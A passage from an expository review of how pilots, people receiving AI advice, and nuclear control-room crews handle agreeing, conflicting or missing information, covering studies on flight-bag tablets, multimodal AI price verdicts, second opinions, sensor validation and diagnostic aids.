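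Most of the pilots' comments about what influenced them concerned earlier stages. Of 85 comments, 19 were about training and procedures, 18 about how clearly a display presented information, and 15 about knowledge of how a source worked. Nine mentioned danger to the aircraft. In seven of these, pilots said they had acted on the tablet because it showed an immediate danger or because avoiding the hazard was the cautious choice. In the other two, the hazard seemed minor and the pilots followed the primary source.

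Three comments show how rules can discourage caution. A pilot who wanted to avoid a flight restriction that appeared only on the tablet might have had to deviate from a controller's clear instruction. Some pilots followed the controller because they feared committing a violation.

These counts come mainly from what pilots said afterwards, so they do not measure how strongly each factor influenced behaviour. The researchers showed pilots a picture of a discrepancy before asking whether they had noticed it, which could have led some to say they had. The observers' checklists from the simulator are better evidence of what pilots noticed. Pittorie and colleagues recommend a study with more pilots to validate the model.

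The first stage of the model may need changing if tablet information moves to the front panel. In the model, a pilot who uses only one source or misses the conflict acts on the primary source. This is plausible when the tablet is off to the side, but pilots in Yeh and colleagues' study looked at the uncertified chart much more when it was in front of them. A pilot who relied on the chart there might follow it without noticing that the navigation display disagreed.

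Pilots' trust in tablets varies with the kind of experience they have. Pittorie, Rebensky and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Influencing Pilot Trust in Electronic Flight Bag Information*, found higher trust among pilots with more flight hours and more experience of the particular application. Trust was lower among those who used a tablet more often and those whose airline had used tablets for longer. Frequent users may have seen more errors, but these correlations cannot establish that.

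### A missing source looks like an agreeing one

Designers can also avoid a visible conflict by dropping one source. In an experiment by Chen and Li, described in a training paper by Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt, people sometimes received sources that agreed, sometimes sources that conflicted, and sometimes a set with one piece missing. They responded to the incomplete set much as they did to agreement, apparently because they assumed the missing piece would have matched the rest.

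Reports from real flights fit this finding. Pittorie and colleagues describe a review by Carstens and others, who found 56 information discrepancies in four aviation safety databases. Half involved conflicting information, 39% incomplete or ambiguous information, and 11% missing information. Pilots were more likely to investigate and change their course of action when information conflicted, and less likely to detect the problem when it was missing, incomplete or ambiguous. Safety databases contain only reported events, so missing information probably accounts for more than 11% of actual discrepancies.

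Carroll and colleagues recommend training pilots to assume that a missing source would have disagreed, and to consider what they would do in that case. Pilots can do this only if they know a source is missing. Someone who receives a single merged answer may not know how many sources went into it.

### One price verdict from photographs and specifications

Many AI systems now combine different kinds of data into a single answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people use such an answer better when they can also see what the system concluded from each kind of data. Their 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had bought or evaluated used cars, but the researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high.

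Participants saw each car's photographs and specifications, along with an AI verdict. To produce the advice, the researchers queried the language model GPT-5.1 three times for each car. Every query included the price. One added only the photographs, another only the specifications, and the third both. The answer to the third query was the overall verdict. Three car experts had determined separately which prices were reasonable.

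Half the participants saw only the overall verdict, and the other half also saw the photo-based and specification-based assessments. Within each half, 60 participants received a written explanation with each piece of advice and 60 did not.

Mishra and colleagues predicted that the separate assessments would help most when they disagreed, because participants would then know that the verdict was doubtful. The results went the other way:

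| | Verdict only | Verdict and separate assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed: correct verdict accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agreed: wrong verdict rejected | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagreed: correct verdict accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments disagreed: wrong verdict rejected | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants accepted the verdict more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed, whether the verdict was right or wrong. When the assessments disagreed, those who could see the disagreement behaved almost exactly like those who could not.

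The researchers' main preregistered prediction, recorded before data collection, was that separate assessments would raise the share of correct decisions. That share rose by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect such a difference reliably. The breakdown in the table comes from an exploratory analysis. Its main finding, that the display's effect differed between agreeing and disagreeing cars, is statistically strong. The figures for wrong verdicts are less certain because they rest on only eight cars of each kind.

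Written explanations significantly raised the share of correct decisions, by about three points, because participants accepted more of the correct verdicts (74.6%, compared with 69.9% without explanations). They rejected 37.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference that was not significant. The students who saw the vehicle aid's full calculation also improved by accepting more good advice, without catching more mistakes.

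Accuracy could rise in this way because the AI was better at the task than the participants. It was right 75% of the time, while the four groups were right between 61.8% and 66.9%. Participants rejected the AI's verdict in 30.5% of decisions, and more than two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes, so anything that persuaded them to agree more often would have improved their scores.

### When agreement says nothing about accuracy

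Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time both when the assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Because agreement did not make the verdict more likely to be correct, the researchers can attribute the change in behaviour to the display.

It also makes the participants' reaction look worse than it would in many real settings. Two sources that agree are usually more likely to be right if their errors are independent. Nobody told the participants that this experiment was different, and they got no feedback that would have let them find out.

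The reaction's effect on accuracy depends on how often agreeing verdicts are correct. Showing the separate assessments increased acceptance of correct verdicts by 9.2 percentage points and reduced rejection of wrong ones by 12.5 points. Three in four of these verdicts were correct, so accuracy on agreeing cars rose by about four points. The same reaction would have raised accuracy by about seven points if 90% of the verdicts had been correct, and lowered it if fewer than about 58% had been.

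An AI system could fall below such a level in unfamiliar cases without any visible conflict. All the assessments came from the same model, so a false belief about a particular car's value could affect them all. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which people learned that they should count only independent support, yet still gave extra weight to agreement between sources that were not independent.

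The results for disagreement are harder to transfer. In a system where conflict between the parts predicts errors, operators could learn to treat it as a warning. Conflict did not predict errors in this experiment, so the results cannot show whether participants would have learned to do so. They are therefore not evidence that displaying conflicts is useless in such a system.

The participants may also have had trouble interpreting a conflict. Nobody had told them what a conflict meant, and each written explanation covered only its own assessment, not why the two differed. The photo-based assessments tended to favour the asking price, so a conflict with them may have seemed unimportant. The researchers did not record whether participants looked at the separate assessments at all.

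Some of the cars on which the assessments disagreed may have looked suspicious anyway. Participants who saw only the overall verdict rejected 46.2% of wrong verdicts when the underlying assessments disagreed, compared with 37.5% when they agreed. These participants had the photographs and specifications, so they may have noticed the same oddities that made the assessments differ. With so few cars, the difference could also be due to chance.

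Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, which would avoid the extra trust that visible agreement creates. This benefit might fade as users learned the rule, because they could infer agreement from a verdict shown alone and become just as trusting.

### A second opinion about the AI's advice

In the car experiment, the overall verdict had already resolved the conflict between its parts, but when a second adviser disagrees with the first, the person has to resolve the conflict. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied this in three preregistered experiments with 428, 516 and 336 online workers. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and received a recommendation from an AI model for each one.

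In the first experiment, some participants also saw another person's judgement of every review. They followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations but rejected more of its correct ones. Both effects were stronger when the second opinion disagreed with the AI more often. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but they took longer to decide and were more confident in the decisions they got right.

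The second experiment tested whether the source of the second opinion mattered. Some participants believed it came from another person, and others believed it came from a second AI model. The effects were similar, so participants seem to have responded to the disagreement itself.

Lu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement largely to second opinions that contradicted correct recommendations. Such contradictions are common. For example, if the AI is right 80% of the time, the second adviser is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the second adviser contradicts 24 correct recommendations and 14 wrong ones in every 100 reviews. A person who became more doubtful at every disagreement would therefore doubt correct advice more often than wrong advice.

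In the third experiment, participants could ask for a second opinion. As a group, those with this option behaved much like participants in the first two experiments, but without the extra decision time. In one condition, where the second opinion usually agreed with the AI, Lu and colleagues found that people who asked at least once followed fewer wrong recommendations, without rejecting more correct ones, than similar participants who had no second opinion. But people who choose to ask may still be more careful in ways not accounted for in this comparison.

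In one experiment that Mishra and colleagues cite, people relied too much on panels of AI advisers that were unanimous and hesitated when the advisers differed widely. A disagreeing adviser sometimes led to better decisions. In all of this work, disagreement usually came with worse advice, so researchers could not easily separate the effect of seeing disagreement from the effect of the worse advice. Mishra and colleagues designed the car experiment to avoid this problem.

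They also cite an exception to the general pattern, in which inconsistencies within a single AI explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. Such an inconsistency may work better than a dissenting verdict because it gives the reader a specific claim to question. But more detail does not always help. Reingold and colleagues found that adding each model's reasons to a simple signal of disagreement could increase over-reliance.

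### From car buyers and online workers to trained crews

Pilots have several advantages over the people in these AI experiments. They know that the panel display is certified and the tablet is not, whereas the car buyers had no way to rank the photo-based and specification-based assessments. Pilots also learn their sources' weaknesses, such as the delay in the ground radar picture, and can often ask a controller or wait for another reading. They often investigated when their sources disagreed, while disagreement changed almost nothing for the car buyers.

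Knowledge also helped in the car experiment, where participants who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong verdicts. But Mishra and colleagues cite a clinical imaging study in which more detailed AI output helped the least experienced people most, so experts may not gain the most from seeing an answer's components. Clinicians in another study preferred an AI's findings about an image to its overall synthesis, because they could weigh the findings themselves. That preference may not mean they would perform better with the findings, since the pilots who preferred the richest traffic display did not follow collision alerts better with it.

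The danger of false reassurance probably transfers better than the indifference to conflict. A pilot has little reason to investigate when the tablet and the panel agree, and training in resolving conflicts will not help if none appears. If both displays take their position from the same faulty receiver, a pilot could be as confident as the watch officers on the *Royal Majesty*. The cockpit studies focused on conflicts, so they provide little evidence of how much agreement increases trained crews' trust.

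Training could give pilots some experience of both. Most training simulators cannot create conflicts between cockpit systems, according to Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt's training paper, but instructors can improvise by changing the weather briefing to contradict the airport's recorded broadcast, altering a flight restriction on the tablet, or having the controller give a traffic position that differs from the display. In the debriefing, the instructor can ask whether the crew noticed the conflict, what they thought caused it and why they chose the source they did.

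## Diagnostic aids and suspect readings in nuclear control rooms

Unlike a pilot, who can compare the tablet with the panel, a reactor operator often sees a single value that software has assembled from several sensors after discarding any that looked faulty. A control room has thousands of measurements, far more than a crew could compare by hand, so software has to do some of this filtering.

Filtering catches many failed sensors, but it can also discard the only correct reading. Diagnostic programs then use the filtered data, so one bad reading left in it can cause a wrong diagnosis. Most controlled experiments on these problems used students, and studies with licensed crews have often been very small.

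### How software checks its sensors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the design of control rooms before it licenses a plant. Engineers call the checking of sensor readings signal validation. The main techniques appear in the NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (NUREG/CR-7264, December 2025). Suppose four sensors measure coolant flow through a reactor core as a percentage of normal, and read 101, 100, 99 and 0.

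One of four flow sensors might read zero while the other three read about 100%. The software first tests whether each reading is plausible and drops the zero, which it attributes to a dead sensor. Including the zero would lower the average to 75%, which would look like a serious loss of flow. The software then compares the other three readings. If it accepts readings within five points of the middle value, all three pass and their average is 100%. A reading of 88% would fail this test.

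The next check, called analytical redundancy, uses a model of the plant. Coolant carries heat out of the core, so reactor power is proportional to the flow multiplied by the rise in the coolant's temperature. If the coolant warms by 30°C at full power and normal flow, a rise of 37.5°C at the same power means the flow has fallen to 80% of normal. The software can compare this estimate with the flow sensors' readings, or display it if those sensors fail.

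The screen then shows the result, ideally labeled valid, invalid, unvalidated or estimated. "Unvalidated" means the software could not check the value, for example because no second sensor was working.

### When a validated value hides a real change

Now suppose that the flow really does fall to 80%. Two of the three working sensors share a blocked pressure line and stay at 100, while the third correctly reads 80:

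| Method | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Average the three sensors | 93% |
| Reject the outlier and average the rest | 100% |
| Estimate the flow from power and temperature rise | 80% |
| Show every sensor | 100%, 100% and 80% |

Rejecting the outlier gives the worst answer here, and the screen would label that answer valid. The A330's airspeed vote has the same weakness when two probes ice up together. The estimate from the temperature rise reveals the error because it uses different instruments, but it would be wrong if a thermometer had drifted. An operator who sees all three readings might still trust the majority, but would have a reason to check the temperatures.

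An error in a calculated value can also lead an operator to change how the plant runs. At the St. Lucie plant in Florida, software slightly underestimated the flow of feedwater, the water that the reactor's heat turns to steam. The indicated reactor power was calculated from this flow, so it was also too low. On June 29, 2006, an operator relying on the indicated power raised the actual power above the licensed limit. If the flow figure had been 1% low, an indicated power of 100% would have meant an actual power of about 101%.

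A study by Brill, which the NRC cites, counted 385 events involving digital instrumentation and control over five years from 1994, or 8% of all event reports filed by US plants. The events included hardware faults, software faults and human errors.

### Safety parameter displays and the control board

After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required US plants to install safety parameter displays. These show the main signs of a reactor's condition on one screen, including whether the core is being cooled. A crew can read the display faster than a wall of gauges, but the display depends on software.

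The display supplements the control board. Crews train to handle an accident without the display, and they need the board to check it. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017) explain in *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* that each gauge in a traditional analogue control room has its own wire to a sensor. A gauge that contradicts the display can therefore reveal a fault in the computer. Agreement between the gauge and the computer proves less, because both may take their signal from the same faulty sensor.

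The Wolf Creek plant in Kansas lost its safety parameter display on June 12, 2006, when a device in the link between the computer and the panel failed. A crew that sees a blank screen knows to use the board, but it may not notice that a screen has frozen. The NRC describes a chemical plant where an overloaded control computer stopped updating its screens. While operators waited for the screens to respond, they kept moving valves until the valves were fully open or closed, which made the problem worse and led to an emergency shutdown.

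The NRC suggests displaying the date and time so that operators can see whether a screen is still running. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2014) built a diagnostic aid for reactor crews, described in *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype*. It displays a green circle that blinks while the aid is working and freezes if the aid stops.

### Sensor failures that look like plant failures

An operator who sees a strange reading has to work out whether the sensor or the plant has failed. Reising and Sanderson, whose research the NRC reviews, showed how a shortage of sensors can make this impossible. Imagine a 1,000-litre tank with 10 litres a minute flowing in and 10 flowing out. The screen shows the level and both flows. In one version of the plant there is no inflow sensor, so software calculates the inflow from the outflow and the change in level. The level sensor then starts to drift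 upwards by 1% a minute:

| On the screen | Inflow calculated | Inflow measured |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Rising by 1% a minute | Rising by 1% a minute |
| Outflow | 10 litres a minute | 10 litres a minute |
| Inflow | 20 litres a minute | 10 litres a minute |
| Apparent situation | The tank is filling | The level contradicts the flows |

An inflow calculated from a false level reading will also be false and will seem to confirm that reading, whereas a measured inflow lets the operator see that the figures conflict. Even with a full set of sensors, the operator cannot always tell what is wrong. If the level reading fell while inflow and outflow matched, the sensor might be drifting or the tank might be leaking.

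Reising and Sanderson tested the effect of missing sensors with four groups of 11 students who ran a simulated pasteurising plant. Two groups had a piping diagram. The other two had an "ecological" display, which also shows relationships between values as shapes, such as a line that tilts when inflow and outflow differ. One group with each display had the full set of sensors and the other had a minimum set. The group with the ecological display and all the sensors made the best diagnoses, and was the only one to diagnose more than half of the faults correctly. The group with the ecological display and the minimum set made the worst diagnoses.

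Moray and colleagues found a related problem in a study for the NRC. They tested a graphic display that drew a curve through readings from 35 sensors, recorded from a simplified reactor simulation. Undergraduates, graduate students and professional operators all detected and diagnosed faults better with this display than with more traditional ones. But when one sensor failed, the curve took on a shape with no physical meaning, even though the plant was normal. With separate gauges, operators could still have used the other 34 readings.

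Two of the nine scenarios in that study involved a faulty instrument, but Moray and colleagues did not analyse them separately, so the study identifies a danger without measuring how much it harms diagnosis. A 2006 experiment by St-Cyr comes closer. Twenty students controlled a simulated heating process while the researcher added random errors to some of its sensors. Performance worsened for students whose display included shapes, but not for those with a plain diagram.

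The NRC does not conclude that designers should avoid graphic displays, because other research has found that the displays help operators handle unexpected events. It also notes that most participants in the sensor experiments were students with little training, and that the simulations had far fewer sensors than a power plant.

### Licensed crews with false readings

Trained crews have more ways to test a suspect reading. The NRC describes a 2019 study at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, in which two crews each worked through five simulated scenarios. In four of the scenarios, indications were missing or wrong during accidents such as a ruptured steam generator tube.

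The crews noticed the bad data in most of the scenarios. Typically, someone pointed out an odd indication to the whole crew, and they compared it with others. Sometimes they did something that should have changed the indication, such as opening a valve, and saw that it did not respond. The Lion Air captain who flew the evening before the accident gained evidence in a similar way by switching the trim power off and back on.

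When crews missed the bad data, they were concentrating on other parts of the accident or on procedural details. Even when they noticed it, they were often confused at first and took longer to manage the accident. Instrument failures also led crews to use the wrong procedures. The operators trusted the displays less when information was wrong than when it was missing. Because the study included only two crews, the researchers could describe how such problems arise but not how often.

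Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, tested what might happen if attackers falsified the displays, as the Stuxnet worm did at an Iranian nuclear facility. A crew of two licensed operators faced two kinds of loss-of-coolant accident in a simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. They faced each kind once with true readings and twice with indicators that falsely looked normal.

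The core had enough cooling in every scenario, and the operators' ratings of workload and performance did not differ significantly between true and false readings. This is weak evidence that false readings are harmless, because automatic safety systems helped the crew keep the core cool. The operators also saw the true readings on the first day of the experiment, when they were still having trouble finding the right panels, which probably made those scenarios seem harder. They also had to do the work of a larger crew.

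The operators noticed that some indicators were inconsistent with their actions, and joked that one scenario "could be a cyber-attack". They told Adams and colleagues that their job was to follow the procedures and stabilise the plant, and that diagnosis normally comes later. Working in this order can protect a crew, because the crew does not always need to know which sensor is wrong before acting. But crews at Halden sometimes chose the wrong procedure because of bad readings, so the protection depends on the accuracy of the readings they use to choose a procedure.

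### Aids that diagnose the fault

A diagnostic aid can make comparisons that a busy crew has no time to make. Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, built one for a simulated nuclear plant and compared operators who used it with others in a model of an ordinary control room. Operators with the aid were better at diagnosing malfunctions that had several causes or that they had not practised in training.

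Sassen and colleagues had also expected that such an aid might make performance worse. Operators might have too little to do if they only followed its advice, or too much if they had to understand and check another system. They found that the aid helped with unpractised faults, but in the icing experiment wrong advice was particularly harmful in unfamiliar conditions.

*Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* describes a spring 1991 test at Halden of DISKET, a Japanese rule-based program for diagnosing faults. Nuclear operators in a full simulator made better diagnoses with it. They also searched directly and narrowly for the cause, while operators without it searched much more widely. A narrow search saves time when the aid has identified the right fault, but it makes the crew less likely to find the real cause when the aid has missed it.

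The Idaho aid's advantage is early warning. In one scenario, Ulrich and colleagues simulated a small leak in a pipe that draws coolant out of the reactor system. The diagnostic software detected a fault within 18 seconds, while the plant's alarms took 26 minutes. The software could not locate the fault exactly or distinguish a leak from a blockage, but it highlighted the components that might be at fault and recommended a procedure for closing off the pipe.

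Operators found the early diagnosis useful but worried that the highlighting could direct them to the wrong information. They wanted the aid to point them to the reduced flow in the pipe, the key reading in that scenario.

The aid also has to rule out a faulty sensor before it diagnoses the plant. Ulrich and colleagues made this a separate step in the 2014 prototype. The prototype marks suspect sensors in blue and gives its diagnosis with a probability, such as 99.9% for a leak in one part of the system. In a later version for the turbine controls, the aid replaces a suspect reading with an estimate and displays a message about the change.

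That message is important because replacing a reading can hide a real fault. In one scenario, each turbine bearing's vibration was checked against that of its neighbours. If two bearings read 3.0 and 3.2 and the one between them reads 6.0, software could treat the 6.0 as a sensor fault and display an estimate of 3.1. But a bearing that was starting to fail could produce the same readings, and the estimate would then hide the first sign of damage.

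Operators preferred a version that showed the discrepancy as a graph over time to one that described it only in text. They also wanted a list of earlier faults, which Ulrich and colleagues thought would help them judge whether a new one was real. The operators still feared that a wrong diagnosis would distract them from the true cause. Ulrich and colleagues responded that operators can dismiss a warning and look at the related components on the same screen. The students in the life-support simulator could also look at the relevant readings, but some still followed the wrong diagnosis.

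These two studies collected opinions and comments from three licensed crews and did not measure their performance. The results show what operators want from a diagnostic aid, but not whether they would catch its mistakes.

### Transparency with licensed operators

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) provides stronger evidence on experts. It reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator. In the first two, the display showed what automation was doing to individual parts of the plant. This automation included controllers, which adjust equipment, and interlocks, which block an action under certain conditions. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures, and separate displays showed its activity.

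Transparency appeared to improve performance in the first two experiments but not in the third, possibly because of the type of automation. When an interlock stops a pump from starting, the operator may not know why, and a display can show what is blocking it. Automation that works through a procedure takes many actions in sequence, which the operator has to follow while watching the plant. The third experiment also used dedicated displays, so the type of automation may not explain the whole difference.

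The result limits what designers can infer from the vehicle experiments, where seeing the aid's full calculation helped students choose between two plans. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the principle to automation that acts as an agent. In their third experiment, they found no benefit from showing the automation's activity, but this does not establish that hiding it would be safe.

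Designers also disagree about what transparency means. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish "seeing into" automation, where operators can observe how it works, from "seeing through" it, where they hardly notice it. They cite emails between the developers of MCAS on the 737 MAX and the regulator as evidence that the developers deliberately chose the second kind. A design brief that asks only for "transparent" automation could therefore produce a display that shows operators how the automation works or one that suppresses that information.

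The same researchers reviewed tests of a prominent model for the first kind, which the US military developed to help people work with independent computer agents. Giving people more information sometimes improved their performance. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and one experiment found no effect on situation awareness. Skraaning and colleagues also found that researchers had built different displays from the same model, so it is hard to tell whether the model or a particular display produced a result.

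### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers expect that as automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people lose situation awareness and cope worse when the automation fails. These researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack model, because a taller tree falls harder. Its main support is a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, which found that the degree of automation predicted all of these effects.

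Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the model with licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full nuclear simulator. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose as automation did more. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that evidence from simple tasks may not apply to complex work.

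Wickens and colleagues replied in the same journal that the experiment did not properly test the model. They objected to the kind of automation it used and how it measured situation awareness, and suggested that it may have been too small to detect some effects. The last objection is a good reason not to treat the missing effects on workload and failures as evidence that no such effects exist. It explains the rise in situation awareness less well, because a small experiment would not normally produce a significant result in the opposite direction. That result depends more on whether the measure of situation awareness was sound.

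Experience without automation may also protect crews. The NRC describes a training exercise in which a computer that guided crews through emergency procedures failed. The crews went back to paper and the ordinary displays, and three people again had to do the work that one had been doing with the computer. They managed the change, but they were relatively new to the computer and already knew how to work without it. A crew that had relied on it for years might find the change much harder.

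Neither a short laboratory task nor a simulator session with experienced crews shows what happens after years of reliance on automation. If a plant adopted more automation because its current operators handled failures well, its operators would still need to keep practising manual work. The NRC cites air traffic control research in which training in manual operations improved recovery when automation failed.

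### Filtering alarms in a chemical plant

Plant operators can also lose track of a fault because they receive too many alarms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, studied this with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided them into four groups:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI decision support |
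|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfiltered | On paper | No |
| 2 | Filtered | On paper | No |
| 3 | Filtered | On screen | No |
| 4 | Filtered | On screen | Yes |

The filter removed non-critical alarms, which makes it a form of alarm suppression. Each participant faced two faults that set off few alarms and one that set off many while the reactor was in danger of overheating. The filter made little difference in the first two faults. In the third, participants with filtered alarms made significantly fewer errors than those without the filter, and kept the reactor under control for longer.

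The benefit is plausible, but another result is hard to interpret. Amazu and colleagues report that the group with unfiltered alarms was more accurate in the flood. They define accuracy as the squared difference between a participant's setting and the middle of the correct range, so a higher number would mean a worse setting. They also made 31 comparisons between the first two groups, and about one or two would reach the usual 5% level by chance if the filter had no effect.

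On-screen procedures had a smaller effect than the filter. People who used them responded faster to the simplest fault than people who used paper, but did not make significantly fewer errors in the flood. The scenarios centred on failures of plant equipment and controls rather than mistaken AI advice, so even the results from the group with AI support do not directly test whether people reject bad recommendations.

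Removing a non-critical alarm also differs from removing a conflicting reading. The filter in the chemical plant reduced the amount of information. However, an alarm that is unimportant in the faults designers expect can be essential in one they did not expect, so operators would need access to the full list when the filtered alarms did not explain what they saw.

### What the NRC asks designers to show

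The NRC's main guidelines for control-room displays are in *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700). Revision 3, published in July 2020, added a section on failing instruments. The 2025 document records the research behind that section and revises a draft that Brookhaven National Laboratory published in 2010. Reviewers use the guidelines to judge designs, but the guidelines are not legally binding.

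The NRC lists the sources of each guideline:

| What the display should do | Main source |
|---|---|
| Distinguish values that a person entered, a sensor measured or software calculated | NUREG/CR-7264 |
| Check data in real time where possible | 1981 criteria for safety parameter displays, a 1989 review of those displays, and NUREG/CR-7264 |
| Mark data that fail a check as invalid | NUREG/CR-7264 |
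| Mark data that software cannot check as unvalidated | NUREG/CR-7264 |
| Label a value's quality, including whether it is an estimate, and give access to the individual sensors | 1981 criteria for safety parameter displays |
| Change visibly when a failed instrument makes information wrong | An earlier NRC review of advanced information systems |

Experiments support the reasoning behind some of these guidelines better than the guidelines themselves. The advice to distinguish measured from calculated values draws on Reising and Sanderson's work. Students in their experiment did better when an extra sensor replaced a calculation, but the experiment did not test whether labeling the calculated value would have helped. The NRC cites its own earlier guidance for the advice to mark invalid and unvalidated data.

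Labeling calculated values also has practical limits. The NRC acknowledges that software calculates much of the safety-critical information in a digital control room, so the label could appear all over the screen. Operators might then stop noticing it, as some airline pilots did with the header that was always on the uncertified chart.

The NRC asks designers to examine how instrument failures would look to a crew. One method it describes, by Kim and Seong, uses a simulator to record the patterns of readings that serious accidents and various sensor failures would produce. Designers then look for patterns that a crew could confuse. A crew could mistake a bad instrument for a plant failure, but the NRC suggests that mistaking a real plant failure for a bad instrument may be the more important error.

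The suggested quality labels do not include one for conflicting data, so a value can be labeled valid even after the software has rejected a sensor that disagreed. Another guideline partly fills this gap by calling for a notice when the plant loses redundancy, such as when one of several sensors drops out. In the coolant example, the crew would then see a flow of "100%, valid" and a notice that one sensor was out of use. That sensor would be the only one reading the true flow of 80%. The crew could discover this by opening the individual readings and comparing them with the rise in coolant temperature.
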